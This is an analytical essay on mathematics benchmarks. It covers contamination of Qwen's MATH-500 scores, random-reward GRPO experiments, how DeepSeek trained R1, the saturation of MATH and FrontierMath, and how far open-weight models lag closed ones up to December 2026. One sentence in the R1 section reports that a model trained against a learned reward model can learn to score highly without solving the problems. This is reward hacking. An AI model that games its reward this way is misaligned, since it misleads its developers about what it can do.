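Another experiment had made researchers doubt Qwen's MATH scores before the completion test. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they barely helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and eventually made it worse.

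Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20%. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Outside them, GRPO drops the updates that would push the probability further away and keeps those that would bring it back, so random updates roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit takes effect. GRPO therefore drops some updates that would lower the probability but none that would raise it, which pushes the probability up. Over many random updates, the model does more of what it was already likely to do.

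Researchers disagree about which existing behavior raises the score. *Spurious Rewards* points to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even when it cannot run the code. Co-author Nathan Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects, in a post titled *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it.

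Wu and colleagues think that the model retrieves memorised answers. To test this, they trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. But their problems also differ from MATH in being long calculations with decimal answers. Writing code without running it would hardly help with these, so the code explanation also predicts no gain from random rewards.

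Much of the apparent gain may come from training the model to cope with an unfamiliar chat format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues used Qwen's chat format and 72.2% when they left it out. Adding the 21.4 points from random rewards to the lower score gives 72.0%, almost the same as the score without the format. The *Spurious Rewards* team later found a prompt that improved the model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt without any training (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*). Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves on its own.

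Two later papers dispute the contamination explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were clean because none of its datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument is weak because Qwen does not list the individual web pages in its corpus, and clean training problems do not rule out a leaked test set.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has better evidence. It trained OLMo-2, another open model, with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. An instruction can therefore bring out useful behavior that random updates then strengthen. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, although it had recalled almost nothing from MATH-500.

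Gupta and Joshi reviewed the debate in October 2026 and regard it as unresolved. They note that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025. Memorisation would explain this, but the gains may also come from a better answer format, which might do little for problems that the model can't solve. The completion test is much stronger evidence of contamination than the random-reward experiments.

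### How much of the score is memory

Even the completion test does not measure how many points contamination added to a model's score. A model can have memorized a question and still have to work out the answer, and Llemma did no better on test problems that appeared in its training data than on other test problems.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when it saw the full questions. If the problems it could recall are no easier than the rest, its score on new problems of the same kind could be anywhere from roughly 39% to 72%. The upper figure assumes that memory gave no help. The lower figure assumes that the model solved every problem it could recall, 54.6% of the test, through memory alone. Its other correct answers, 17.6% of the test, would then come from the remaining 45.4% of problems, a success rate of 39%. Narrowing this range would require comparing accuracy on recalled and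 unrecalled problems of equal difficulty, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

The calculation applies to the base model, but Qwen's published lead comes from tuned models. Given 60% of each question, the tuned 7B model answered 31.8% correctly, down from 53.6% before tuning, although its score on full questions rose. The tuned model may rely less on recall, or it may just be less likely to complete a partial question.

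Newer exams offer another check on contamination. On AIME 2024, Qwen2-Math 72B solved 6 of the 30 problems and Qwen2.5-Math 72B solved 9, compared with 1 for GPT-4 Turbo and 7 for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had specialised for mathematics. But the exam took place months before Qwen released either model, and the 7B base model could complete the text of a fifth of its questions.

AIME 2025 is a cleaner test. Averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, the tuned 7B model scored 12.5% on the 2024 exam and 10.6% on the 2025 one. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) used the same model in a search that solved 14 of the 30 problems from 2024, 15 of the 30 from 2025 and 14 of the 30 from 2026. The search made over 110 calls per problem and checked attempts against the true answers, so these scores are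 a poor measure of the model's ability. The lack of a drop after 2024 suggests that memory added little on this exam, but it can't show the same for MATH, where the model recalled far more.

It is uncertain whether Qwen2.5-Math 72B was really better than GPT-4o on MATH. Its lead was 4.8 points, and a modest benefit from memorization would be enough to produce that. Wu and colleagues did not test the 72B model, but among the Qwen3 base models, the larger ones recalled more. GPT-4o may also have seen the test problems, but OpenAI does not offer its base model, so outsiders can't run the same completion test on it.

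The best evidence that Qwen's lead reflected more than memorization comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate problems that Google compiled for its Minerva model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of almost none of these problems, yet in Qwen's tests the 72B model solved 120 of them and GPT-4o solved 100. That lead is only 20 problems, and scores on this set vary a lot with the test conditions. The tuned 7B model scored 37% in Qwen's tests and 26% in tests by Wu and colleagues.

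## September 2024 to December 2026: reasoning models, saturation and the remaining lag

At the start of September 2024, open-weight models had almost caught up on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of the benchmark. In Epoch AI's runs, the new DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 46%, against 48% for GPT-4o, then the best closed model. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 81% and widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 35.

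A week later, Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose open model, scored 58%, reducing the gap to 23 points. But the full o1, which OpenAI released in December, scored 29 points higher than Phi-4, the best open model Epoch AI had tested by then.

### What reasoning models changed

o1 is a reasoning model, which means that OpenAI trained it to write a long chain of working before it answers. In that working the model can check a step, notice a mistake and try another approach. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a set of results on 500 MATH problems, shows how much this helps, because it includes models that can run with or without the extra working. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% without it and 91.6% with it. Nvidia's open-weight Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super went from 71.2% to 91.4%.

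OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so other developers couldn't simply train their models on the full reasoning. Qwen had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, by 27 November 2024, the date of Willison's *QwQ*. It scored 90.6% on MATH-500, according to Qwen's description in DeepInfra's *QwQ-32B-Preview*. DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and scored higher.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

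DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained the base version of its general-purpose model V3 with GRPO, the method it had used for DeepSeekMath. This time a program set the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one and checking that the response had the required format. DeepSeek avoided a trained reward model because, over a long training run, the model being trained can learn to score highly without solving the problems.

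R1-Zero saw no worked examples of long reasoning, yet its answers grew longer during training and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore added several stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
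3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 solutions that passed rejection sampling, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. It fine-tuned the base model again on all 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek reported 97.3% on MATH-500 for R1 and 96.4% for o1. LMMarketCap, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists the same two scores and gives 97.9% for o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1. On Level 5 problems, R1 scored 93% and o3-mini 95%, according to Epoch AI data reproduced in a report by the investment firm BOND. Based on these rounded scores, o3-mini made noticeably fewer mistakes, failing about 5% of the problems compared with about 7% for R1.

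R1 also wrote more text to reach its answers. In one Vals AI example, it wrote over 26,000 characters on a problem that o3-mini solved in about 10,000. R1 averaged 2 minutes 36 seconds per response in Vals AI's tests, compared with 14 seconds for o3-mini, although response time also depends on the hardware.

### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models.

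DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32B Qwen model to test whether distillation was necessary. That model scored 91.6% on MATH-500 and 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size scored 94.3% and 72.6%. The two methods look nearly equal on MATH-500 because both scores are close to the maximum, but distillation has a large advantage on AIME, which is harder.

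The distilled Llama 8B is the most informative case for MATH because contamination is less likely to explain its score. Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, could complete very few MATH-500 questions from memory, unlike Qwen's models. DeepSeek reported 89.1% for the distilled Llama, while Meta's own tuned version scored 44.4% in Vals AI's tests. Those tests are somewhat harsher (R1 scored 92.2%, five points below the score DeepSeek reported), but that accounts for little of the difference. Test problems could still have entered through the 800,000 training examples, which DeepSeek did not publish.

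Direct reinforcement learning on a 32B model could also produce much better results than it did in DeepSeek's trial. In March 2025 Qwen released QwQ-32B, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, starting with mathematics and code. *Compact Reasoning* describes QwQ-32B as a rival to R1 at a much smaller size.

### The lag at each score

The table gives the lag at different Level 5 scores, based on the models Epoch AI tested. The first row is the ten-month example used earlier to define the lag.

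| Level 5 score | First closed model | First open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) | 10 months |
| 25–35% | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 7 months |
| 40% | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 25 days |
| 45% | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| 50–55% | o1-mini and o1-preview (September 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 7 days |
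| 80% | o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |

The lag drops from seven months at 35% to 25 days at 40%, but this does not reflect faster open development, because the same open model, Qwen2-72B, was the first to pass both thresholds, with a score of 43%. The lags differ because different closed models passed the thresholds first. GPT-4 Turbo was the first above 35%, with 36%, and GPT-4o was the first above 40%, with 48%.

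The seven-day lag is even less meaningful as a measure of catching up. Qwen2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and Qwen did not make it by copying o1 in a week. Closed models had made no progress on Level 5 since GPT-4o in May, and then o1-mini passed every score from 50% to 80% at once. If OpenAI had released o1 eight days later, an open model would have reached 50% first.

An open model may have been the first to pass 50% on Level 5. The table omits models built only for mathematics, and one of these, Qwen2-Math 72B, beat GPT-4o on the full MATH test in August 2024, about a month before o1 came out. GPT-4o scored 47% to 48% on Level 5, so Qwen2-Math probably scored above 50%.

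The 45% row is uncertain for a different reason. Four open models scored between 43% and 46% that summer, and with 1,324 problems, the random error on each score is more than a point. Llama 3.1 405B's score of 45% is also rounded. If its true score was just below the threshold, DeepSeek-V2.5 was the first open model to pass it, and the lag was 116 days.

The lag at 80% is the best measure of how long open developers took to reproduce a new method, because no open model reached 80% without reasoning training. But R1 may not have been the first open model to reach it. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 90.6% on MATH-500, slightly above the 90.0% that DeepSeek's paper lists for o1-mini, so it would probably have scored around 80% on Level 5 as well. If so, the lag was 76 days rather than 130. It is uncertain which open models first reached scores from 60% to 75%, though some December 2024 releases may have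 reached the lower end of that range, about three months after o1-mini.

### When MATH stopped separating the best models

By the end of January 2025, MATH-500 could no longer reliably rank the leading models. LMMarketCap lists o3-mini 0.6 points ahead of R1, a difference of three problems, but in Vals AI's tests R1 was ahead by 0.4 points, or two problems. Each model also scored about five or six points lower in Vals AI's tests than on LMMarketCap's list, a much larger difference than the gap between the two models in either source.

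Scores rose slightly further during 2025. GPT-5 leads Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* with 99.4%, or all but about three of the 500 problems, and o3 has 99.2%. In Vals AI's last update, on 9 January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is first with 96.4%, and the best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, has 94.8%, or eight fewer problems solved. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on MATH because the scores are saturated, meaning too close to the maximum to show further progress.

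Some of the remaining errors are simple slips. In an example on Vals AI's page, a model has to add the squares of three cotangents. It correctly estimates them as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, which add up to about 9, but gives the sum as 8 and gets the final answer wrong. Problems like this measure how often a model makes slips more than how difficult a problem it can solve.

### Harder mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath partly replaced MATH. It consists of mostly unpublished problems written by experts, and its hardest section, Tier 4, originally had 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them. DeepSeek-V3.2, released about two months after GPT-5 Pro, solved one, and according to AIGazine no other Chinese open-weight model solved any. AIGazine, using Epoch AI's data, puts Chinese models about seven months behind on FrontierMath.

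OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an advantage. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI has never seen.

Closed models have since saturated Tier 4 too. The best score on a revised version of the test is now 100%, compared with 22% for GPT-5 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5* profile). The gap between that 100% and DeepSeek-V3.2's score is not meaningful, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is about a year old and solved its one problem on the older version. In September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August (Epoch AI's *AI in math*). A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check.

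### The lag on broader tests

Since 2025, most estimates of the lag have used indices that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and those published by Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) both calculate lags from Artificial Analysis's indices.

| Published | Measure | Lag | Source |
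|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Separate benchmarks | 6 months (GPQA Diamond) to 20 months (MMLU) | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

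The fall from 2024 to 2025 partly reflects a change of method. For its ECI estimates, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, therefore counts as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126. In the May 2026 analysis, requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average lag from four months to six.

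The small rise between the two ECI estimates is weak evidence that the lag grew. The 90% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also averaged the first estimate across score levels and the second across days. Averaging across days gives a longer lag, because the best open model falls further behind each day until a better one replaces it. In Raschka's figures, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December.

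Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 337. By December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, tests each era's models on a separate set of benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. It concludes that this time halves with each era. On its broader tests, R1 came 12 points short of o1, and an updated version closed that gap only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On MATH, open models had caught up in about four months, so MATH understated the lag.

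The halving of the lag is based on three eras and depends on which closed model starts each one. In the latest era, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to pass GPT-5.2. Raschka's release-day lags show no such decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo in 2026.

### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) disagrees with the estimates of three to four months. It collects about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks, using thresholds as in the table for Level 5. In May 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose problems are not openly available. In both groups, the lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have been longer since.

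Open models may lag further on private benchmarks because their developers train more heavily towards public tests, or filter test problems out of their data less carefully. Epoch AI also considers heavier training towards public tests plausible, and warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for that reason. Qwen's models can recall MATH-500 questions, which shows that test problems do get into training data. But the public and private benchmarks also differ in content. All three that Ihle and colleagues class as reasoning tests are private, so the longer lag could partly reflect a weakness in reasoning.

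Results from individual private tests conflict. Kimi K3 came third, behind two Claude models, on an index that Vals AI builds from private tests in fields such as law and finance, according to the company blog Gradient. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test of tax work, however, Kimi K3 passed none of its attempts and GLM 5.3 passed 0.4%, while the best closed model passed 10.8%. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, so nearly all models score close to zero, including GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. The tax results show that the best closed models are ahead, but not by how many months.

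Tests of skills that developers are less likely to have targeted provide more useful evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged closed ones by about seven months at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly in September 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Both lags are longer than the three to four months on the general indices and shorter than Ihle and colleagues' estimate for private benchmarks.

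Poor hosting could make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their problems secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other companies, whose faulty set-ups sometimes lower the scores. Ihle and colleagues can't rule this out, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of about four months, because a fault that large should be easy to notice. On the ECI, a four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

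The private estimate may also be too high for other reasons. Some private benchmarks have tested few open models, so a threshold can appear uncrossed when an untested open model could already have crossed it. Ihle and colleagues excluded cases where they thought this likely, but that required judgement. They also note that testing more closed models gives closed developers more chances of a lucky early score.

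Counting unreleased models, by contrast, would lengthen these lags, which all start when a closed model becomes public. Its developer may have had it for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. For Claude Fable 5, they assume a delay of 114 days, counted from when Anthropic's Mythos model might have finished training. Open developers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the lag.
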